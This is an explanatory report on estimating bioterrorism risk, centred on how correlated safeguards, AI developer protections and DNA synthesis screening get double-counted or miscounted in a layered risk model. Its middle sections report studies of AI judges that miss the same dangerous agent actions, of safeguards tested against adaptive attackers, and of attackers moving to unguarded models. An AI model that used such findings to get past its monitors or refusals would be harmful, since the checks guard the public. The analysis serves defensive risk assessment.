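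The report's figures for science graduates are inconsistent. The 50% appears above a table that gives 26%, with a range of 10% to 70%, and the summary gives about 33% in a row mislabelled "caught or stopped". The table's headcounts imply 40%, because 100,000 of the 250,000 people who could do the laboratory work could complete both stages.

The 26% and the 33% may be the median and mean of one distribution. Righetti often assumes a lognormal distribution, which is skewed. If 90% of it lies between 10% and 70%, its median is the geometric midpoint of that range, 26%, and its mean is about 32%. He does not give this explanation, which fits both numbers but not the 50%.

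With AI assistance, multiplying the model's central values gives an annual chance of an epidemic of about 1.1% if the probability of operational success for the two less expert groups is 26%, and about 2.0% if it is 50%. The published result is 1.05%, so the increase to 50% seems to have been left out of the calculation. If so, the model makes a much smaller allowance for correlation than the one described in the text.

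### The theory of coincident failure

Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to make programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. They hoped that a case that made one version fail would rarely make the others fail, so that the chance of all the versions failing together would be the product of their individual failure rates. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) summarises the theory that followed and applies it to AI systems that write and check software.

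Eckhardt and Lee, who worked out the basic model, supposed that some inputs are harder than others for everybody. Let b(x) be the chance that one component fails on input x, and t(x) the chance that the other does. If the two fail independently on any given input, the chance that both fail, averaged over all inputs, is:

P(both fail) = E[b(x)] × E[t(x)] + Cov(b(x), t(x))

E is the average, and the covariance measures how much b and t rise and fall together. In the two-attacker example, the "input" is an attacker, and a check "fails" when it lets the attacker through. The product of the averages is 0.068 and the covariance is 0.102, so their sum is 0.17. The covariance is positive whenever the same inputs tend to be hard for both components, even if the people who built them had no contact with each other.

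Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently, using 27 programs written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ghanem attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes in the same hard places. Work done by separate organisations is therefore not necessarily independent.

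Correlation between safeguards can also be negative, so that attackers who pass one check are less likely to pass the next. Littlewood and Miller showed that components built by deliberately different methods can, in principle, fail together less often than independence predicts. Suppose the first check is still the one in the example, which the skilled fifth of attackers pass with probability 0.9 and the rest with probability 0.1. The second is an interview, which the skilled attackers pass with probability 0.1 and the rest with probability 0.3. Its average pass rate is also 0.26, but only 0.042 of attackers pass both checks, compared with the 0.068 that independence predicts. In this case, multiplying the averages would overstate the risk.

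The integrator can express the same idea with a correlation, ρ. If two checks have pass rates p₁ and p₂, then:

P(pass both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With both rates at 0.26, the formula gives 0.068 at a correlation of zero, 0.17 at the two-attacker example's correlation of 0.53, and 0.26 at a correlation of 1, the same as for one check alone. Double counting is an extreme case of ignoring correlation, because an effect that two panels both credit is perfectly correlated with itself.

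For more than two layers, Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, gives limits on how often all of them can fail together. Without any information about correlation, the strongest guarantee is that the combined failure rate is no higher than that of the best single layer. If the only source of correlation is a common cause that occurs with probability at most γ, the limit tightens to γ + (1 − γ) × (the product of the layers' separate failure rates when the common cause is absent). If three layers each miss 10% of attempts and a shared flaw disables all of them 2% of the time, the limit is 2.1%, compared with 0.1% if they were independent. Adding seven more such layers would lower the limit only to 2.0%.

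Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten layers of protection that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if the failures are independent, but once in ten if they are perfectly correlated. Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm with seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, and tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share the same weaknesses. The analysis is theoretical, so it identifies possible common causes of failure but not how often they occur.

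Dividing attackers into groups can remove some of the correlation. In the two-attacker example, multiplying within each group gives the right answer, because everyone in a group has the same chance of passing. Righetti partly achieves this by making separate estimates by education, though people with the same degree still vary in ability. Another option is to add a node for the shared cause.

### Measurements of AI defence layers

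Two studies from 2026 measured how often layers of AI defences fail together. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, examined five checks that review an AI agent's proposed actions, such as deleting a database, before they happen. One was a set of fixed rules that look for patterns in the text of the action, and the other four were AI models acting as judges. The test set contained 1,119 actions, including 560 that the checks should have blocked.

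| Pair of checks | Miss rates separately | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and one AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two judges missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time, compared with its overall miss rate of 10.5%. The rules and the judge were close to independent. Yang also converts the results into an equivalent number of independent layers. When an action counts as missed unless the check itself stopped it, any two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules plus one judge to about 1.9 to 2.1.

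Improving one layer may not improve the whole system. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, from 13.9% to 11.1% on the stricter count. But when Yang combined the rules with any three of the judges, the extra rules caught nothing that the combination had missed without them. A panel that studied only the rules would correctly report the improvement, but an integrator who multiplied the layers' miss rates would then wrongly lower the estimated risk by a fifth.

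Rules and judges may not remain nearly independent under other conditions. Nobody in the study was trying to get past the checks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. On one outside set of cases, where every layer missed most of the dangerous actions, the rule-judge pairs were about midway between independence and complete overlap.

In the same study, some checks referred an action to a human reviewer instead of allowing or blocking it, and one judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether Yang counted these referrals as catches or misses. The same choice can cause errors in a risk model built by separate panels. If the AI panel counts a referral as a catch and another panel also credits human review, the model counts the reviewers twice. If the AI panel counts it as a miss and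 the model has no node for human review, the model omits the reviewers.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied a harder case, in which the attacker knows about each defence and adapts to it. They placed seven safeguards around two open-weight chat models from 2023 and tested them with 100 harmful requests. As a baseline for judging whether two safeguards failed on the same requests more than expected, they ran the same attack twice on the main model with no safeguards. The two runs succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation distinguishably higher than that.

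The safeguards' failures were still correlated, but the study could not attribute the correlation to similarities between particular safeguards. Some requests were easier to get answered than others whatever the defence, which is Eckhardt and Lee's explanation for shared failures. Adjusting for how easily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the correlation among pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, an AI classifier that screens requests and responses. In Yang's data, difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the correlation between judges, depending on how he measured it. The source of the correlation matters to someone choosing which safeguard to add, but an integrator who multiplies separate failure rates gets the wrong answer whatever the source.

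Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared predictions based on testing safeguards one at a time with the measured performance of all seven together. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, the prediction was too optimistic. One problem is that testing two safeguards, each against its own tailored attack, shows whether the same request can get past both, but not whether a single attempt would. A panel that relies on such separate tests has neither the conditional probability that the chain rule requires nor the failure rate of the assembled system.

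These studies could measure joint failure because the researchers could test every layer on the same cases or harmful requests. No comparable set of attempts exists for barriers as different as a DNA supplier's screening and a police investigation, so experts have to estimate the conditional probability of failure.

### Three errors that look alike

Suppose an integrator finds 0.26 at each of two nodes, both times described as credit for checks on customers. The model multiplies the two values to get 0.068. This could be wrong for three reasons.

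There may be only one check, which both panels have credited. In that case, the true pass-through probability is 0.26, and one panel's credit should be 1.

Alternatively, two checks may work separately but tend to stop the same people, as in the two-attacker example. Both panels are right to give credit, but the second should have given 0.65 instead of 0.26, and the true figure is 0.17.

Finally, one check may work only if the other does. Suppose a supplier verifies customers' identities and compares their names with a watchlist that includes every attacker. An attacker who orders under their real name passes the identity check but has a 26% chance of getting past the watchlist. An attacker who uses a false name has a 26% chance of getting past the identity check, and the watchlist then finds no match. Either way, 26% of attackers get through. The identity panel assumed a false name and the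 watchlist panel assumed a real one, so their two figures never apply to the same attempt.

| What the two credits of 0.26 represent | Model's figure | True figure | True figure if one check disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, credited twice | 0.068 | 0.26 | 1 |
| Two separate checks that tend to stop the same people | 0.068 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Two checks that each depend on the other | 0.068 | 0.26 | 1 |

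The identity check and the watchlist produce the same numbers as a single check counted twice, but an integrator who deletes the watchlist as a duplicate will mislead anyone deciding what to fund. Without the watchlist, every attacker could get through by ordering under their own name. The model should credit the pair once, at 0.26, and record that losing either one removes the whole effect. Similar dependence arises when several safeguards need the same staff or equipment. Dung and Mai note that all AI safety techniques rely on fallible things, such as the people who write the code and the devices that run it.

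Deleting a credit is also the wrong correction when two separate checks tend to stop the same people. It raises the model's figure from 0.068 to 0.26, when the correct figure is 0.17, so an estimate that was too low by a factor of 2.5 becomes about 50% too high. To choose the right correction, the integrator needs to know how many checks there are, whether each would work without the other, and what share of the people who get past the first would also get past the second.

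## Where do refusal training and other developer safeguards enter the estimate?

Panels from three specialisms could each have reason to account for AI developers' safeguards. Machine learning experts estimate what help an AI model provides, biologists estimate how much that help improves a novice's chances, and security experts estimate whether attackers can obtain it. Suppose that refusal training lets through three in ten dangerous requests. If all three panels lower their numbers for it in full, the integrator multiplies the AI-assisted risk by 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.027, instead of 0.3, and that part of the estimate is about eleven times too low.

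### What each safeguard does

Some safeguards change the AI model itself. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses the term "capability limitation" for methods that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, often by filtering the training data. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to decline requests for it.

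Other safeguards are outside the AI model. An input classifier is a separate program that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones, and an output classifier does the same to answers before the user sees them. The developer also logs what users ask, looks for suspicious patterns and bans the accounts responsible. It can also restrict who has access to the model. SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* describes how Anthropic gave a model with strong hacking abilities to selected companies and government agencies before releasing it more widely.

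| Safeguard | What it changes | Panel best placed to credit it | How to test without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | What the AI model knows | Machine learning | Train another model on unfiltered data |
| Refusal training | Which requests the AI model answers | Machine learning | Use a version without the training |
| Input and output classifiers | Which requests and answers get through | Machine learning or security | Switch the classifiers off |
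| Account bans | How long a suspicious user keeps access | Security | Give testers exempt accounts |
| Restricted access | Who can use the AI model | Security | Give testers access |

The third column leaves out biologists because they are asked only about what happens after the novice has the AI model's answers. If they estimate how much a novice gains from those answers, they should normally give every safeguard in the table a credit of 1. Data filtering is an exception, because it can make answers worse without stopping them. Biologists who find gaps in a filtered model's answers should lower their estimate, unless the machine learning panel has already lowered its own for the same gaps.

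### Capability tests with safeguards on and off

A capability test scores an AI model's answers to a set of problems. Developers publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The integrator has to find out which version of the model the developer tested to know which safeguards already affect the score.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises what several recent system cards conclude about biology. Anthropic applied its stronger protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds to pursue known biological weapons. The company also acknowledged that, without safeguards, Opus 4.8 would probably match or exceed the previous version's dangerous capabilities in biology. Because that judgement assumes no safeguards, a panel that starts from it can lower its risk estimate to account for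 refusals, classifiers and account bans, but not for data filtering, since any filtering has already shaped what the model knows.

Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, but still deployed safeguards as a precaution. Readers can't tell from that result alone whether the safeguards were active during the tests. NTI, a security organisation that is convening a working group on biological tests, warns that without consistent reporting, people may mistake the effects of a test's configuration for properties of the AI model.

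Refusals can make a capable model look incapable. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested four AI models on a long virology problem and scored refusals as zero. Two refused most or all of the prompts, which lowered the average score. As in the phishing trial, the average already includes the safeguard's effect. If the machine learning panel reports that average as the models' capability, the security panel should not lower the risk estimate again for the same refusals.

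If testers run the same problems with and without the safeguards, an integrator can measure the credit directly as the ratio of the two scores. SecureBio, a research organisation that tests AI models for developers, asks for a version close to the one on sale and another without safety filters or safety training. The ratio describes only the requests in the test. Developers use red-teaming to find out how safeguards hold up against people trying to defeat them. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes red-teaming from benchmark tests by its adversarial setting.

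### A laboratory trial without classifiers

Neither kind of test measures how much an AI model helps a person doing laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial on that question. Righetti, who built the GovAI model, co-authored it.

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 at a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no AI, and the other 77 could use both the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

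The main measure was completion of the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three, so there was no sign that AI gave an advantage. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The most notable difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers then pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

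These results don't rule out substantial uplift. The researchers had expected 18.8% of people to finish without AI and 40.4% with it. Far fewer did, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI models are also more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating the results as a worst case.

The safety classifiers were off, so an integrator can credit classifiers elsewhere in the risk model without counting them twice. Refusal training is less clear, because an AI model without classifiers may still have been trained to refuse. If the models kept that training, it probably made little difference, since the participants were doing ordinary laboratory tasks and did not need to ask about weapons. Crediting refusals of weapons-related requests separately therefore looks legitimate, but an integrator should ask the researchers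 which versions of the models they used.

The trial also gave participants the materials, a working laboratory and access to the AI models, so the effects of DNA screening, account bans and restricted access can be counted at other nodes without double counting.

As in the malware study, the credits for AI safeguards apply only to the uplift, because an attacker can still use the internet if a chatbot refuses to help.

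### A computer-based study with safeguards on

Zhang and colleagues also studied novices, but with the developers' safeguards in place. Participants worked at a computer on eight sets of biology problems, some involving troubleshooting virology experiments or designing pieces of DNA. Ten people with non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with AI and working with the internet alone. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience, each worked under only one of these conditions, usually on a single task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

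AI raised the novices' average accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about 3.4. The 4.16-fold increase in accuracy reported in the abstract is actually an odds ratio, so an integrator who multiplied 5% by it would wrongly get 21%. On a test of practical virology, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The comparison with experts somewhat favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes for each question and the experts had 15 to 30.

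The study with safeguards on found a larger uplift than the laboratory trial, but the tasks were too different for this comparison to show whether safeguards make a difference. Answering questions about an experiment is easier to do with a chatbot's help than carrying one out, and neither study compared versions of the same AI model with and without safeguards.

The safeguards were on, so the 17% already includes their effect. A panel that uses this result should not count again the effect of refusals or classifiers as they worked in mid-2025. It could still count account bans and restricted access, because the researchers supplied the access. The practical obstacles of laboratory work belong to another node.

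If developers have since strengthened their safeguards, the uplift should be multiplied by the ratio of the new pass-through probability to the old one. For example, if the safeguards of 2025 let through half of the available help and today's let through a tenth, the ratio is 0.2, so the uplift falls from 12 percentage points to 2.4 and accuracy falls to 7.4%. Multiplying by 0.1 instead would give an accuracy of 6.2% and count the old safeguards twice. This error is smaller when the old safeguards were weaker.

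Zhang and colleagues believe the developer safeguards were very weak. They report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming them. Entering 0.896 in a risk model as a pass-through probability would be a mistake, because the figure comes from AI systems that labelled participants' written comments. The published list of prompts for those comments included no question about safeguards, so someone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no difficulty. Another label in the same analysis, "LLM refusal", was applied to 22.1% of the group that had no AI, which suggests that labels of this kind are unreliable.

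It is also unclear what the percentage is a percentage of. The published figures for the AI group are consistent with difficulty in eight of 77 cases, but only 57 people took part in the whole study. The researchers may have counted each person's work on each set of problems separately.

Zhang and colleagues think that plausible but wrong answers may obstruct misuse better than refusals, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. With this safeguard, the AI model would answer as often as before, so a machine learning panel that counted refusals would miss the protection. The biologists would need to account for it in their estimate instead, because novices would follow the bad advice and fail.

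### Published estimates of safeguard strength

Marshall and colleagues at SecureBio ran the widest comparison of refusals. They wrote 398 requests that AI models should refuse from the general public, and submitted each one ten times to each of 52 models. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% to 96.4%. Eight versions of Anthropic's Claude exceeded 90%, while the highest rate among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, was 47.1%. Developers also publish their own figures. According to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026), Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on bioweapons requests for its Muse Spark model.

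Subtracting a refusal rate from 1 does not give a reliable estimate of q, because the test used single, direct requests and made no attempt to get round the safeguards. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, examined resistance to deliberate circumvention. Multiple frontier models failed to meet its minimal standard, which was based on a fixed list of readily accessible methods. A refusal test can also make safeguards look too weak, because Marshall and colleagues counted any substantive answer as a failure, whether or not it was accurate enough to help anyone.

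A rate per request also differs from a rate per attacker. An AI model that refuses 95% of requests has a pass-through probability of 0.05 for one request. An attacker might make ten requests with independent outcomes. If any one answer is enough, the chance of getting help is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the attacker needs all ten answers, the chance is close to zero. The integrator has to know which of these the security panel had in mind.

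A model's average refusal rate can also differ greatly from its rate on a single topic. For the four models that refused most often, one topic accounted for 42–45% of the requests they wrongly answered. The researchers withhold the topic's name for safety. Some of these models answered as many as 83% of the requests on that topic, but only about 5% overall. If a node in a risk model depends on that topic, its q should be closer to 0.8 than to 0.05.

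Safeguards also change after release. The researchers retested four models on 2 July 2026, only weeks after the first run, using the same requests and grading.

| AI model | Refusal rate, first run | Refusal rate, 2 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that safeguard scores changed from one day to the next. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the share of hazardous requests answered halved between two runs, so a panel using the first run would use a figure twice as high as a panel using the second. If the machine learning panel meets in May and the security panel in July, they may credit different safeguards under the same name.

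The experts in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* judged AI safeguards and DNA screening together, so their forecasts don't separate the effect of AI safeguards from that of screening.

### Attackers who use unguarded models

A developer's safeguards protect only against people who use that developer's guarded models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which deals with AI models built for biology, notes that monitoring, revoking access and screening outputs all depend on the developer controlling how people use the model. Once anyone can download the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the developer can no longer enforce these safeguards, and the same is true for chatbots. An open-weight model's refusal rate in a test is therefore little reason to lower the estimated risk from a capable attacker, although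 the model still lacks knowledge that was never in its training data.

The simplest correction is a weighted average. If a share w of attackers would use guarded models and the rest would use equally helpful unguarded ones, the credit is:

c = w × q + (1 − w)

With q at 0.1 and w at 0.7, the credit is 0.37. Even perfect safeguards on the guarded models could not bring it below 0.3. The value of w has to come from judgement, since nobody can survey a representative sample of attackers. It should also describe the attackers who reach the node in question. Those skilled enough to succeed in the laboratory may be more likely to run a model of their own, so a credit based on the average attacker could overstate the effect of safeguards on them.

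This average assumes that attackers choose an AI model once and stay with it, but an attacker refused by a guarded model can try another. The invented example below allows for this switching and for unguarded models being less capable. Novices succeed 1% of the time without AI, 5% with a guarded model's full help and 4% with an unguarded model. Seven in ten attackers start with a guarded model, and its safeguards let one in ten of those attackers through.

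| Assumption | Average uplift (percentage points) | Credit applied to uplift |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 3.7 | 1 |
| Safeguards protect against everyone | 0.37 | 0.1 |
| Safeguards protect only against users of guarded models | 1.18 | 0.32 |
| As above, but attackers who meet refusals switch to an unguarded model | 3.07 | 0.83 |

In the last row, safeguards that stop 90% of the people who encounter them reduce the uplift by only 17%. When attackers can switch freely to unguarded models, the capability gap between guarded and unguarded models, which is one percentage point here, limits how much the safeguards can reduce the uplift.

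Marshall and colleagues call this behaviour "model shopping". The least restrictive of their 52 models answered 379 of the 398 hazardous requests (95.2%) on its own, and combining six models raised the figure only to 97.5%. About 60% of the requests got an answer from at least one of the four leading closed models they retested in July.

Attackers need only one AI model to answer, so defenders benefit if the models tend to refuse the same requests. Correlation has the opposite effect on layers of defence, where attackers have to pass every check and so benefit if the checks tend to fail together. If the four July refusal rates were independent, all four models would refuse only about 25% of the requests, and at least one would answer the other 75%. In fact, at least one model answered only 60%, which suggests that the models' refusals overlap. The comparison is rough, because the researchers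 counted a request as refused in this analysis only if the model refused it at least seven times out of ten.

How much protection this leaves depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Marshall and colleagues cite an estimate of four months, which Edwards and Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI published in May 2026. That estimate is for general capability, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

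Even a short lag between guarded and open-weight models makes a large difference to an estimate of annual risk. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a guarded model on 1 January and in an open-weight model four months later. Attackers use whichever model will help them, and their attempts are spread evenly over the year. A safeguard with q = 0.1 then has a credit of 0.1 for four months and 1 for the other eight, which averages 0.7 for the year. A security panel that looked only at the guarded model would report 0.1 and understate the uplift by a factor of seven. In the following year, the credit for guarding that capability would be 1, although the closed models might by then have new capabilities that their safeguards still protected.

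### GovAI's proposed standard for evaluating safeguards

Much of the difficulty in accounting for safeguards in the estimate comes from figures that omit the date, the AI model's version or the kind of attacker. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, June 2026) addresses the lack of an agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between companies, and makes seven recommendations under four principles.

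Under the first principle, comparability, developers should report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, along with how often their safeguards block harmless requests. They should also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the AI model performs when someone does. An integrator could then use the ease of bypass to account for the safeguard at one node, and the model's performance after bypass to account for its capability at another.

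The second principle is that developers should assess each major way they offer a model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. A risk model would then need a separate q for each version and an estimate of how many attackers would use that version. The third principle is that developers should specify how safeguards will strengthen as AI models become more helpful in biology, and report how they reassess those safeguards when new findings emerge.

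The fourth principle, preserving legitimate science, complicates risk models. GovAI recommends trusted-access programmes that can relax restrictions for vetted researchers in exchange for extra oversight. These researchers probably include many people with doctorates in laboratory biology, the group that accounts for most of the baseline risk in Righetti's model. A credit for safeguards measured on the public version of the AI would be too large for any of them who turned to terrorism, unless the extra oversight compensated for the looser restrictions.

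GovAI notes that current evaluations concentrate on safeguards in the AI model itself and don't cover everything around it, such as access controls and monitoring after release. A panel that relied on such an evaluation to decide how much safeguards reduce risk would omit account bans unless another panel added them. GovAI also outlines a framework for combining the results for all these safeguards into overall "safeguard levels", which evaluators could judge against different kinds of attacker. A combined level would fix the omission because it would include access controls and monitoring, but a security panel that also credited account bans separately would count them twice.

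## Where does DNA synthesis screening enter the estimate?

DNA synthesis screening applies to a purchase regardless of what advice the buyer had, so the integrator should credit it against the baseline risk as well as the uplift. AI developers' safeguards reduce only the uplift. Panels on materials, laboratory work, operations and policy may each have a reason to count screening. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

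### How suppliers screen orders

Biologists often order DNA from companies that build it to their specification. According to Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, the company checks the ordered sequence for links to pathogens, toxins and other biological risks. If it finds a sequence of concern, it investigates the customer, the customer's institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA. Many suppliers follow a common protocol through an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but Gammack calls this largely an honour system.

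The integrator has to know how the two checks fit together. Suppose 100 attackers place orders. The sequence check flags 80 of them, and the investigation stops 60 of those 80. The other 40 attackers get their DNA, 20 because their orders raised no flag and 20 because the investigators cleared them, so the pass-through probability is 0.4. Now suppose a DNA-supply panel reports that 20% pass the sequence check, and a counter-terrorism panel reports that 25% pass the investigation. Multiplying the two gives 5%, an eighth of the true figure. Multiplication would be right if every order had to pass both checks, but here an order goes ahead if either check clears it. If the supplier also verifies every customer at the start, the integrator should multiply the probability of passing that check by the 0.4.

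### What the law requires

The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House issued a framework that made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. Funding recipients could buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that met the framework's requirements, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a summary by ASPR, part of the US health department. An executive order in May 2025 required federal agencies to revise or replace the framework.

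The replacement came on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and screen orders with a system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide for research institutions, notes that the older approach relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves.

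The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that also serve customers bound by the policy may choose to screen everyone, but no federal rule requires them to. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could close this gap. The Senate bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter asking for a legal duty to screen, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

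Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She also argues that American rules on market access may spread screening to other countries through commercial incentives, without a treaty. A model of global risk would need a separate q for each market, because a voluntary scheme and a legal duty may differ in strength.

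These changes make "current screening" ambiguous in a question to experts. A panel in late 2024 would have had the first funding rule in mind. A panel a year later would have known that the government planned to replace that rule, and a panel in 2027 will be answering while new rules are being phased in. The integrator should ask every panel about the same date and give each one the same description of the rules.

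### Where panels can credit screening

Credit for screening fits most naturally in a node for obtaining materials, estimated by people who know the DNA synthesis industry. Righetti's model for GovAI has no such node and counts screening under operational success instead. Righetti divides the work of engineering a virus into stages, and rates acquiring materials as a "medium" obstacle and the laboratory stages as "hard". Laboratory success assumes that the equipment is already in hand, so a panel estimating laboratory success should give screening a credit of 1.

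A virologist might still account for screening there unintentionally, by picturing a novice who waits months for an order or has to make do with whatever arrives. If the virologist relies on the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the estimate leaves screening out, but case histories of failed plots may include people who failed because they couldn't get what they needed. Cases from before 2010 predate the first American guidance, however, so they provide little evidence of how well screening works now.

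Adding a materials node to GovAI's model would count screening twice unless the integrator also removed screening from the operational node. Suppose the less expert groups' 33% operational success is the product of a 50% chance of getting past screening and a 66% chance of overcoming everything else. A DNA-supply panel then enters its own 50% estimate for getting past screening at the new node. If the operational figure stays at 33%, multiplying the two nodes gives 16.5%, half the correct figure. The integrator has to raise the operational figure to 66% before multiplying.

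The reporting rule in the new American policy creates another overlap. Verified screening systems will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a counter-terrorism panel could lower its estimate because of an order that the supplier had already refused.

### Credit for a new legal requirement

A policy panel may want to show how much a screening law would reduce the risk. If the other panels have already credited voluntary screening, the right factor is the ratio of the new q to the old one, as with strengthened AI safeguards. For example, if voluntary screening has a q of 0.5 and a law binding all suppliers would lower it to 0.2, the factor is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4.

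The American policy of November 2026 should lower the risk estimate less than such a law would. Suppose that 40% of attackers order through institutions with federal funding, that the policy has the same factor of 0.4 for them as the law would have for everybody, and that nothing changes for the rest. The overall factor is then 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 1, or 0.76. The full rules apply only in the last quarter of 2027. If the earlier phases have no effect, the factor for that year is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.76, or 0.94. A panel that used 0.2 because "screening is now mandatory" would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost five.

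The 40% would also differ between groups of attackers. The funding rule applies at universities, and people with doctorates in laboratory biology, who account for most of Righetti's baseline risk, are more likely than others to have access to one. The policy could therefore reduce risk more than its limited scope suggests.

Expert forecasts about mandatory screening don't apply directly to this policy. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a scenario in which major economies require DNA companies to screen both customers and orders. That is much closer to the proposed legislation than to a condition on research grants.

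### The survey question on obtaining DNA

The median expert in the survey thought that 10% of science graduates could acquire a dangerous virus's DNA if the law did not require screening, and Righetti treated this answer as a lower bound. Entering this 10% in a model as a q of 0.1 for screening would be wrong for two reasons.

A world without a legal requirement still has voluntary screening, so the 10% is an estimate with safeguards in place. Many graduates would also fail for reasons unrelated to screening, such as not knowing what to order. If 20% would succeed with no screening at all, the credit for voluntary screening is 10/20, or 0.5. Comparing the 10% with an answer for a world with mandatory screening would give the credit for the law, not for screening as a whole.

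Righetti's operational node covers only people who could also do the laboratory work, and the survey doesn't establish what share of them could get the DNA. In his baseline, he estimates that about 10 of 1,000 science graduates could make the virus, while the survey implies that 100 could get the DNA. If the two abilities are unrelated, one of the 10 could get the DNA, which is 10%. If all 10 are among the 100, the figure is 100%. The survey is consistent with anything in that range. The 10% figure is a lower bound if people who are good in the laboratory are no worse than other graduates at obtaining materials, which seems a safe assumption.

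### Evidence on coverage and detection

To calculate q for screening, an integrator needs to know what share of attackers' orders goes to suppliers who screen, and what share of those orders the suppliers stop. Real attackers place too few orders for anyone to measure either share.

Published figures tend to count DNA synthesis providers. China has about 34% of the world's providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, so a US-only rule would leave a large part of the industry uncovered. But this count doesn't account for the providers' size or show how many already screen voluntarily.

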